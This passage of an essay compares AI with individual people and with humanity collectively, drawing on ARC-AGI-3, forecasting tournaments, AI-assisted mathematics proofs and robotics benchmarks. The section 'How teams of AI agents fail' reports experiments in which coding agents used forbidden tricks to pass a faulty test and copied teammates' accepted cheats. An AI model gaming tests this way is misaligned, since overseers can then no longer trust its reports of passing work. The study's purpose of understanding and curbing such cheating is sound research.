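| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Between July and September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the provider's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

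The models did this by building something close to the world models Hawkins requires. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow in which order, in a compressed notation of its own. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra was given a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what had happened on the screen. Zeng and colleagues built this approach into the software around the model. Their system writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the history of play and uses it to plan. By July the system had reached about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing their parameters.

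A good memory accounts for much of the gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled once the software kept earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations, with no change to the model. The method also does not need a large data centre. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agents tested guesses with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

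These results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines excel only at what they have practised. They also count against Hawkins's expectation that systems without brain-like reference frames will learn new things slowly, at least where a player can write the new thing down as rules. But each game is a small, static task in which the rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. None of this is true of forecasting an election or driving through roadworks, and ARC Prize says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The score also measures only the number of actions, not the computation used, and Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. And a player can forget a game as soon as it ends, so a perfect score is little evidence of what a system would retain after a year in a job.

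### Learning over a series of assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work that is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task is a series of five assignments within one role, and the agent must pass one to unlock the next. Later assignments depend on earlier ones, so the agent may need a file it has already produced, a client's preferences or the lesson of an earlier mistake. All the models had frozen parameters but could keep notes from one task to the next.

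The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. The systems could resubmit after detailed feedback on a failed attempt, but this added a median of only 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems in the study.

The scores understate how often agents succeed at the levels they attempt, because an agent that fails the first level is marked as failing all five. If a system had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the ladders and pass 46% of all levels, which is close to what the best system achieved. The result is therefore consistent with an agent that does about three quarters of its assignments acceptably, with no sign that it improves much along the way. This inference is rough, since later levels may also be harder. The exam scores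 AI systems against a list of requirements, not against people, and stronger models than Opus 5 were available by December 2026. Even so, the small gain from feedback is some evidence against the view that current agents learn on the job as a good new employee does.

### Can a language model become a continual learner?

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the weakness is deep, because language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, and he argues that imitation cannot produce a continual learner. When a person spends a year in a new field, the connections in their brain change. To imitate that person at the end of the year, a model with frozen parameters would have to calculate the effect of all that learning from whatever record of the year was in its input, in effect running a second learning system inside itself. Byrnes's argument covers only imitation,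 but he also doubts that the further training developers now add can fix the problem.

Other doubters put more weight on how efficiently models learn. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models then adapt quickly to similar new problems. On other subjects, the doubters say, the models fall back on weaker abilities and need far too many examples. An assistant that had to hear the same correction 200 times before changing its behaviour would be no use in an office.

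People who think present methods will be enough can point to a good record. Larger models and more trial-and-error training have overcome many weaknesses that critics called fundamental, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in less than nine months. They also have an economic explanation for the lack of progress on continual learning. A company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to build one that keeps learning, since each customer's version would have to start again at the next upgrade. If frequent replacement stopped bringing gains, companies would have more reason to work on the problem. Slow training also does not mean that a model must learn slowly in context, because training can improve how it uses new information.

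Both sides might be right about different kinds of knowledge. A new tax rule or banking policy is already text, so an agent can store it exactly and apply it the same day. The feel of a helicopter's controls and an experienced manager's sense of which supplier will let the company down are hard to put into notes. Learning such skills probably requires changing the model's parameters. Byrnes's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a lasting machine lead in work that depends on these skills, though retraining could partly compensate where a skill stays useful for longer than the time between model releases.

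An agent can share whatever it manages to write down. Tablan and colleagues let each of their two models read the notes the other had built up. Mistral Large improved by 22 percentage points with Claude's notes, and Claude improved by about 7 with Mistral's. They also cite earlier work in which another model's notes made performance worse, so sharing does not always help. But when it does, all the other machines can learn about a change in the world after only one has encountered it.

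## Whether AI can match humanity taken together

Once machines share what they learn, it makes more sense to compare a population of machines with humanity as a whole than to compare one machine with one person. But "humanity as a whole" can mean several things, and machines might outperform it in one sense but not in another.

### Three yardsticks

AI can be compared with the best human in each field, with an average over many people, or with an organised group that divides the labour. For a hospital patient with an unexplained fever, the first is the world's best diagnostician, and the second is the diagnosis that most of a hundred doctors would give. The third is a group in which a nurse takes blood, a technician grows bacteria from it, a radiologist reads the scan and a pharmacist checks the dose. A program could diagnose the fever better than both the best diagnostician and the hundred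 doctors and still be unable to treat the patient.

Averages are surprisingly hard to beat, because individual errors partly cancel. When several people estimate the same quantity,

(error of the average)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 40%, 60% and 80%, and it rains, so the ideal forecast was 100%. They are off by 60, 40 and 20 points, an average squared error of 1,867. Their average forecast of 60% is off by 40 points, a squared error of 1,600. That is lower by 267, which is the variance of the three forecasts. The third forecaster still did better than the average forecast. If all three had said 60%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

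This puts a population of copies at a disadvantage. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *N* forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*. If the correlation were 0.2 for people and 0.8 for copies of one model, averaging a hundred forecasts would remove 79% of the variance for the people but only 20% for the copies. These correlations are invented, but copies of a model share the same training and therefore many of the same mistakes.

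No such formula exists for the organised group, which is closest to what Hawkins means by the things people do collectively. The group's success depends on having at least one member with each skill the work requires, and on everyone passing the work on without spoiling it.

### Too many skills for one machine

Hawkins's third premise is that human abilities are too varied for any machine to surpass them all, since no machine can be everywhere and do everything. This argument is stronger against a single machine than against many copies of one. If human work consisted of 10,000 specialities and a machine needed a month to learn each, it would take 833 years to learn them all, and what it learned first would be long out of date by the end. If 10,000 copies each learned one speciality, they would finish in a month.

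The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a population of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. No member has to be cleverer than a person. Bostrom expected such a system to do best at problems its members can split into parts and check separately. Hawkins's point about being everywhere still partly applies, because ten thousand copies would need robots to work in ten thousand operating theatres.

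Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including JEPA's designer Yann LeCun, object to the list of skills itself in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In their view, people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival, poor at many others, and unable to see their own blind spots. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player ever, yet it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore see a checklist of human skills as arbitrary and impossible to finish testing. They would instead judge a system by how quickly it learns new and useful skills. By that measure, not knowing Bhutanese history would not count against a machine that could learn it in an afternoon.

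However, they agree with Hawkins about the single machine. Because resources are finite, they expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to lose to a specialist at each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real jobs such as law, medicine and accounting all involve reading, arithmetic and planning, so skill at one helps with the others. Forecasting suggests that general systems can come close to specialists. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

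### Intelligence as a property of groups

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger (2026) call it a category error to compare AI with individuals, because human intelligence belongs to groups. They argue that no scientist, engineer or artist works alone, and that language itself is a collective achievement. They also say that AI systems "process information in isolation" and do not cooperate, which is a poor description of agents that read each other's notes and divide up a task.

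Their point about data is stronger. About 80% of online content is in ten languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but only a few hundred appear consistently on the internet. Much of what humanity knows is therefore missing from the training data, and an agent cannot look it up either. The problem is less severe for widely spoken languages. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026), for example, describes an AI agent that worked out election results from Ethiopian documents in Amharic.

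Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his view that corporations, democracies and religions are superintelligent because they can do things individuals cannot do alone. One of his examples is the Japanese Kaizen system, in which factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and used it to improve their own steps. Teaching every worker everything about making a car was impossible, so someone had to judge which information mattered most.

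Weyl also stresses common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs aloud. In a December 2025 lecture summarised by the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl said that "we are the superintelligence" and urged his audience to treat AI as part of collective human systems.

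James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, from a research team at Google, agree that intelligence is social but go further, arguing that each past leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and the system was in that sense more intelligent than the scribe. Their paper *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) reports a similar effect inside language models that reason in writing before they answer. Training that rewarded only correct answers led such models to produce debates between different points of view, and the models became more accurate when researchers amplified the debate.

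Agents can also copy themselves, divide a problem among the copies and combine the results. Evans and his co-authors expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of agents, and later trillions, in mixed groups they call centaurs.

This is a good argument against the idea of one enormous machine mind, but it is little reassurance to people. If humans became so capable by forming groups, machines can form groups too, and most of the minds in the predicted society would be artificial.

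Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups also produce collective stupidity. Academic science yields less and less for the money spent on it, which suggests to Holme that collective intelligence does not keep growing with the size of the group. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now be in balance, in which case agents that learned from human knowledge would get stuck where people did. Holme does not claim to know whether this is so, and he distrusts both analogies with human society and promises from people with a financial interest. The 2026 results in mathematics make it hard to believe that agents are stuck in that field.

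### Two collectives that overlap

People use AI, so humanity and AI can't be cleanly separated. If humanity's tools include AI, then humanity can do whatever AI can do, and no machine can ever surpass it. Hawkins would then be right by definition, but a worker would learn nothing from that about whether employers will still need people. Comparing AI with people who don't use it is not much more useful, since fewer and fewer people work that way.

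A more useful question is how much people and AI each add when they work together. Researchers could measure this by testing how much worse people do without the AI, and how much worse the AI does without people. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI for research. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasting agents still need.

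### Forecasting tournaments

The most careful comparisons of AI with groups of people come from forecasting. Forecasting is also a changing task in Hawkins's sense, because the answers do not exist yet when forecasters make their predictions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

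| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for people |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The professionals did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, although they had taken nine of the top ten the season before. Since no single bot beat the four best people, averaging seems to have helped the bots at least as much as it helped the professionals. But a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

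The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

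ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are computer-generated from data series such as share prices. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these as well.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company offers forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions, and it admits that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

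In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price, which already expresses a probability, so they can do well by repeating it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no real advantage would pass the usual 5% test by luck. A market price is a kind of average over many traders, so the AI systems started from the crowd's answer on these questions. Neither they nor the superforecasters demonstrably improved on it.

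Open tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He is more impressed by the machines' speed, since an AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Alexander adds that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks, so an equally accurate machine can answer many questions that nobody would have paid people to answer.

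AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will happen *if* something else does. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters. Organisations need to know what will happen if they raise a price or close a factory, so they depend on such questions. Conditional questions also test a forecaster's world model. To measure this skill, the institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

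Neither human nor AI forecasters have been good at predicting AI itself. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize.

### Problems that whole fields had left open

Famous open problems are a demanding test because AI is measured against what an entire research community has managed over decades. AI settled several of these problems in 2026.

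| Problem | Open since | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | How many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | More than Paul Erdős conjectured |
| VP versus VNP | Late 1970s | Is a matrix's permanent fundamentally harder to compute than its determinant? | Yes |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | How fast does the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grow? | As *n*^2.25 |
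| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | How regularly do the prime numbers occur? | As regularly as Bernhard Riemann conjectured |

The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP differ. For matrix multiplication, people had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many experts expected it to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (November 2026), OpenAI published a method in October that lowered it to 9/4, and then a proof that no method can do better. Because this result contradicted what many experts expected, the AI did more than fill in details.

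The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by no more than about √*x* · log *x*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. He wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every logical step.

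Volunteers confirmed it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks.

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the whole proof without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
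4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check with Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but does not prove any of them. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they cannot yet fully explain to each other why.

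These results relied on human work. The Riemann proof uses published theorems and Mathlib, both collective human products, and Alpöge chose the problem and worked on it with Claude. Earlier mathematicians had the same literature and could choose the same problem, but they did not have the AI.

The successes are also weak evidence about how often AI fails, because companies rarely announce which of the thousands of open problems in mathematics their models could not solve.

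### Ciphers and video games

Historical ciphers avoid some of that uncertainty, because a list of unsolved ones existed before AI systems tried them. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) quotes Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps such a list online, as saying that people using AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. AI was competing here with hobbyists and historians who had no organisation to assign the work.

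The volunteers who rebuild video games are closer to an organised group. A finished game is machine code that people can hardly read, and the volunteers write readable source code that produces the same program. Teams used to spend years on a single game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do this work, and the community site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reports the site's explanation that AI had broken the community side of the work.

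The job suits AI agents unusually well. As TechSpot notes in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), a computer can automatically check the result against the original game, so an agent can keep trying until the two match. The volunteers also worked in their spare time, and a paid team would have been stronger competition. But the closure suggests that a human collective can lose its lead because its members stop taking part, a possibility Hawkins's argument leaves out. People join such projects partly for the company and the challenge, and if AI removes those reasons, the group's skill may disappear too.

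### How teams of AI agents fail

Machines must also work together to replace an organised group, and they can spread bad habits as easily as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using a trick in the code to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code.

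| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Record contains a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94% is too large to explain that way. Rejecting a cheat had a limited effect because other agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to follow.

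Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing agents may therefore be an easy way to limit such cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. In a separate team experiment, honest warnings reduced cheating. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. Warnings did much less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

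The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

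These experiments weaken the idea that copying a capable agent thousands of times is enough to produce a good organisation. A shared record lets a whole population learn from one agent's discovery, but the cheats spread by the same route. People copy each other's misconduct too, so the results don't prove that machines cannot form good organisations. Evans and his co-authors argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles like those of a judge or an auditor, as into the agents themselves. The effect of the honest warnings suggests that such roles could help.

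### From one field to all of them

In forecasting, AI roughly matches small teams of excellent forecasters. In parts of mathematics, code-breaking and decompilation, a few people with AI have overtaken whole communities. Hawkins therefore cannot assume that collective effort alone will keep people ahead in any one field. But these fields suit AI unusually well, because their materials are mostly digital and answers can eventually be checked. Courts, schools and foreign ministries can seldom establish so clearly whether their decisions were right.

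Machines could match people at most skills and still fall short on projects that need many of them. Suppose a project needs 20 different skills, and machines match people at 90% of all skills. If the 20 skills are chosen at random, the chance that machines match people at all of them is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 99% of skills, it is 82%. Machines could therefore seem unable to run whole organisations for a long time, then become able to run most of them after a fairly small improvement. The change would probably be less abrupt in practice, because skills are related and a project can often succeed despite a weak contributor.

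None of these contests put a population of machines in charge of anything as varied as a hospital, or required them to handle physical objects, as hospital staff must when they take a patient's blood. Until machines can do this work, an organisation of AI agents could hire people for the skills it lacks, as companies now hire contractors.

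## What AI can do in physical tasks

Drawing a patient's blood is harder for a machine than interpreting the test results. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that engineers found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how complicated it is. Abstract reasoning, he thought, is so recent that people still find it hard.

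Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, considers picking up a coffee mug much more complex than predicting the next word in a sentence. The task involves the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

If the pattern lasts, machines could outdo people at mathematics and law while nurses, plumbers and cooks keep their lead.

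### Touch, variety and the shortage of data

Rodney Brooks thinks touch is the main obstacle to robot dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch. He describes an experiment in which a person picked up a match and lit it within seconds, then needed about four times as long after researchers had numbed the fingertips. The person could see and move as well as before. Brooks concludes that robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of human hands, because a video does not record what the hand feels.

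Robot makers have begun adding touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with these sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. But China's Science and Technology Daily reports in *世界模型* (2026) that the industry has no agreed standard for whether training data should include touch and force, or how to align them with images. One company therefore cannot easily train its robots on another's recordings.

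Variety is a second difficulty. Every home has different objects in different places, and Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called this a bigger challenge for robots than agility or dexterity. The problem remained in August 2026, when the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree named weak generalisation as the field's biggest bottleneck, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Rare situations make it worse. If a bag tears once in a thousand jobs, a thousand recordings of ordinary work will contain about one example of how to respond.

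The shortage of data makes both problems harder. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but nobody had recorded robot movements on a similar scale. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material large models train on. The table shows what NVIDIA used to train GR00T 2, a robot model it presented in November 2026, as reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026).

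| Training data | Hours | Time to play it without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Video filmed from a person's point of view | 403,000 | 46 years |
| People working with hand-held robot grippers | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| Robots under a person's remote control | 23,500 | 2.7 years |

The total is about 50 years, or one two-thousandth of Goldberg's figure. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot data contains movements as well as images. The gap is closing quickly. NVIDIA (2026) had trained the version of GR00T it released in April on just over 20,000 hours of human video, so the amount grew about twentyfold in seven months.

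Companies are paying heavily for more data. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Goldberg instead recommends that engineers use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, so that the robots can collect data while they work.

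### How developers train a robot model

Most current robot models learn in roughly four stages.

1. Developers start with a neural network that has already trained on images, text or video from the web. It can recognise a cup and interpret an instruction, but it cannot control an arm.
2. They train it on videos of people using their hands. These videos contain no robot commands, so GR00T 2 learns to predict the next images as well as the robot's next movements. From a video of a person pushing a part into a slot, it can learn how the part behaves.
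3. People demonstrate tasks by steering a robot remotely. Each recording pairs what the cameras saw with the commands that moved the joints. This is the most useful data and the most expensive, because an hour of it takes an hour of a person's and a robot's time.
4. The robot tries the task itself, and developers use its mistakes to improve the model.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the last stage as a loop. When a robot fails, for example because a garment is inside out or an ingredient falls off the scoop, the developers record demonstrations of that situation, retrain the model and return it to the robot. One company used this loop to teach its robot to smooth the rough edges of metal parts in four days. Robots can also practise in simulators. Figure trained the part of its system that controls whole-body movement in more than 200,000 simulated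 environments at once.

A model that has been through the early stages of training can learn a new task from very few examples. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. It succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration of the task, 71% after one demonstration and 95% after five. The five demonstrations totaled less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

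These results weaken the argument that machines always take a long time to learn physical skills. The general training takes a long time, but developers do it only once. After that, a few examples are enough to teach a new skill only if the general training included similar work. Liu Dong, who runs a Chinese robotics company, says in 钛媒体's *物理AI的落地拷问* that a model trained on warehouse work learns quickly from a few examples of sorting or carrying, but has trouble learning housework this way.

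### Demonstrations and measured trials

A video of a robot making a bed shows that it succeeded once, but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it published videos of the model controlling real robots that handled a Rubik's cube, unscrewed bottle caps and painted. 易 notes that Anthropic had not published systematic success rates for these demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for NVIDIA, reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 new tasks "at least once" without demonstrations. This can be consistent with its average success rate of 40%, because a single success is enough for a task to count as completed.

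*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained the same way, but without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, did so in 9%. Figure ran and published the trial itself, and a robot that leaves almost half its chores unfinished is of limited use in a home. But the comparison is valuable because it isolates the effect of the extra data.

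The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) launched a broader set of tests, called REAL, on 24 November 2026. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) gives the first results. BAAI tested ten models on 50 tasks with real robots, averaging ten attempts per model on each task. The Chinese model InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 66.56 points. In simulation, ten models attempted 98 tasks, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first with 59.83 points. π0.5 was 19 months old, which suggests that specialised robot models had not improved dramatically in that time.

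A third REAL test used questions instead of movements. Thirty models averaged 83.8 points for scientific understanding but only 37.8 for short-term memory. A robot with poor short-term memory may lose track of whether it has already salted a soup, even if it can predict how salt affects the soup.

BAAI presents REAL as a neutral standard, but it released two robot models on the same day, so it also competes in the field it tests. Its president, Wang Zhongyuan, says in 界面新闻's *对话智源研究院王仲远* (2026) that developers often tune their models to do well on robotics leaderboards, and that he cannot always tell which leaderboards to trust. He says success rates can drop from 90% on a leaderboard to 10% on site, though he gave these figures as an illustration, not a measurement.

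### Giving a language model a body

General language models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can also control robots, often by writing programs. They improved very quickly in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robotics benchmarks. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best systems could do at least 80% of the time rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in late November. It had risen only from 17% to 25% in the year before August. Language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every specialised robot model.

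Language models still perform poorly on real robots. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark, the best model completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation.

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that its developers opened to the public on 28 November, helps to separate understanding a job from controlling a body. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes simulated workplaces in which a model has to make coffee or bubble tea, scan shopping at a till and do similar work. The model gets the information a new employee would get, but no step-by-step instructions. Nine models attempted 16 complete jobs under two conditions. In one, the model moved two free-floating grippers, and in the other it controlled a simulated two-armed robot with a limited range of joint movement.

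| Model | Floating grippers | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

None of the other six models finished a job with the robot body either. The task, the objects and the physics were the same in both columns, so controlling the arms must account for Fable's drop from five to zero. But Fable also failed 11 jobs with no body to control, so understanding the work was a problem too. Each model tried each job only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

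Errors also build up over a complete job because each stage starts from whatever the last one left behind. If the robot does not press the ground coffee firmly enough, the espresso goes wrong and so does the latte. Opus 5.5 completed 49% of 80 stages when each began from a correct starting point. Jobs averaged five stages, so it would finish about 3% of them if each stage independently had a 49% chance of success. It did somewhat better, completing 2 of 16 jobs, probably because some jobs are easier than others.

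Programs might succeed in a simulator only because its physics is inaccurate, so the researchers tested three short tasks on a real robot: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. Programs that GPT-6 Astra had written and debugged in simulation worked 85.6% of the time on the real robot. Success rates were 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation, depending on the task. This drop is fairly small, but all three tasks are much shorter than making a latte.

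### Speed and endurance

Fable 5.2 spent about five hours on each complete job, whereas a barista makes a latte in a few minutes. Much of the model's time goes on computation. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 18.56 seconds on average to decide on one action in an NVIDIA test, while a small version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds, or about 150 times less. Developers therefore often use a language model to plan the work and check the result, and a fast robot model to move the hands. When NVIDIA combined the models this way to assemble three types of toy, the robot succeeded 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each type. GR00T 2 alone succeeded between 71 and 84 times, because it recovered less well after dropping a part.

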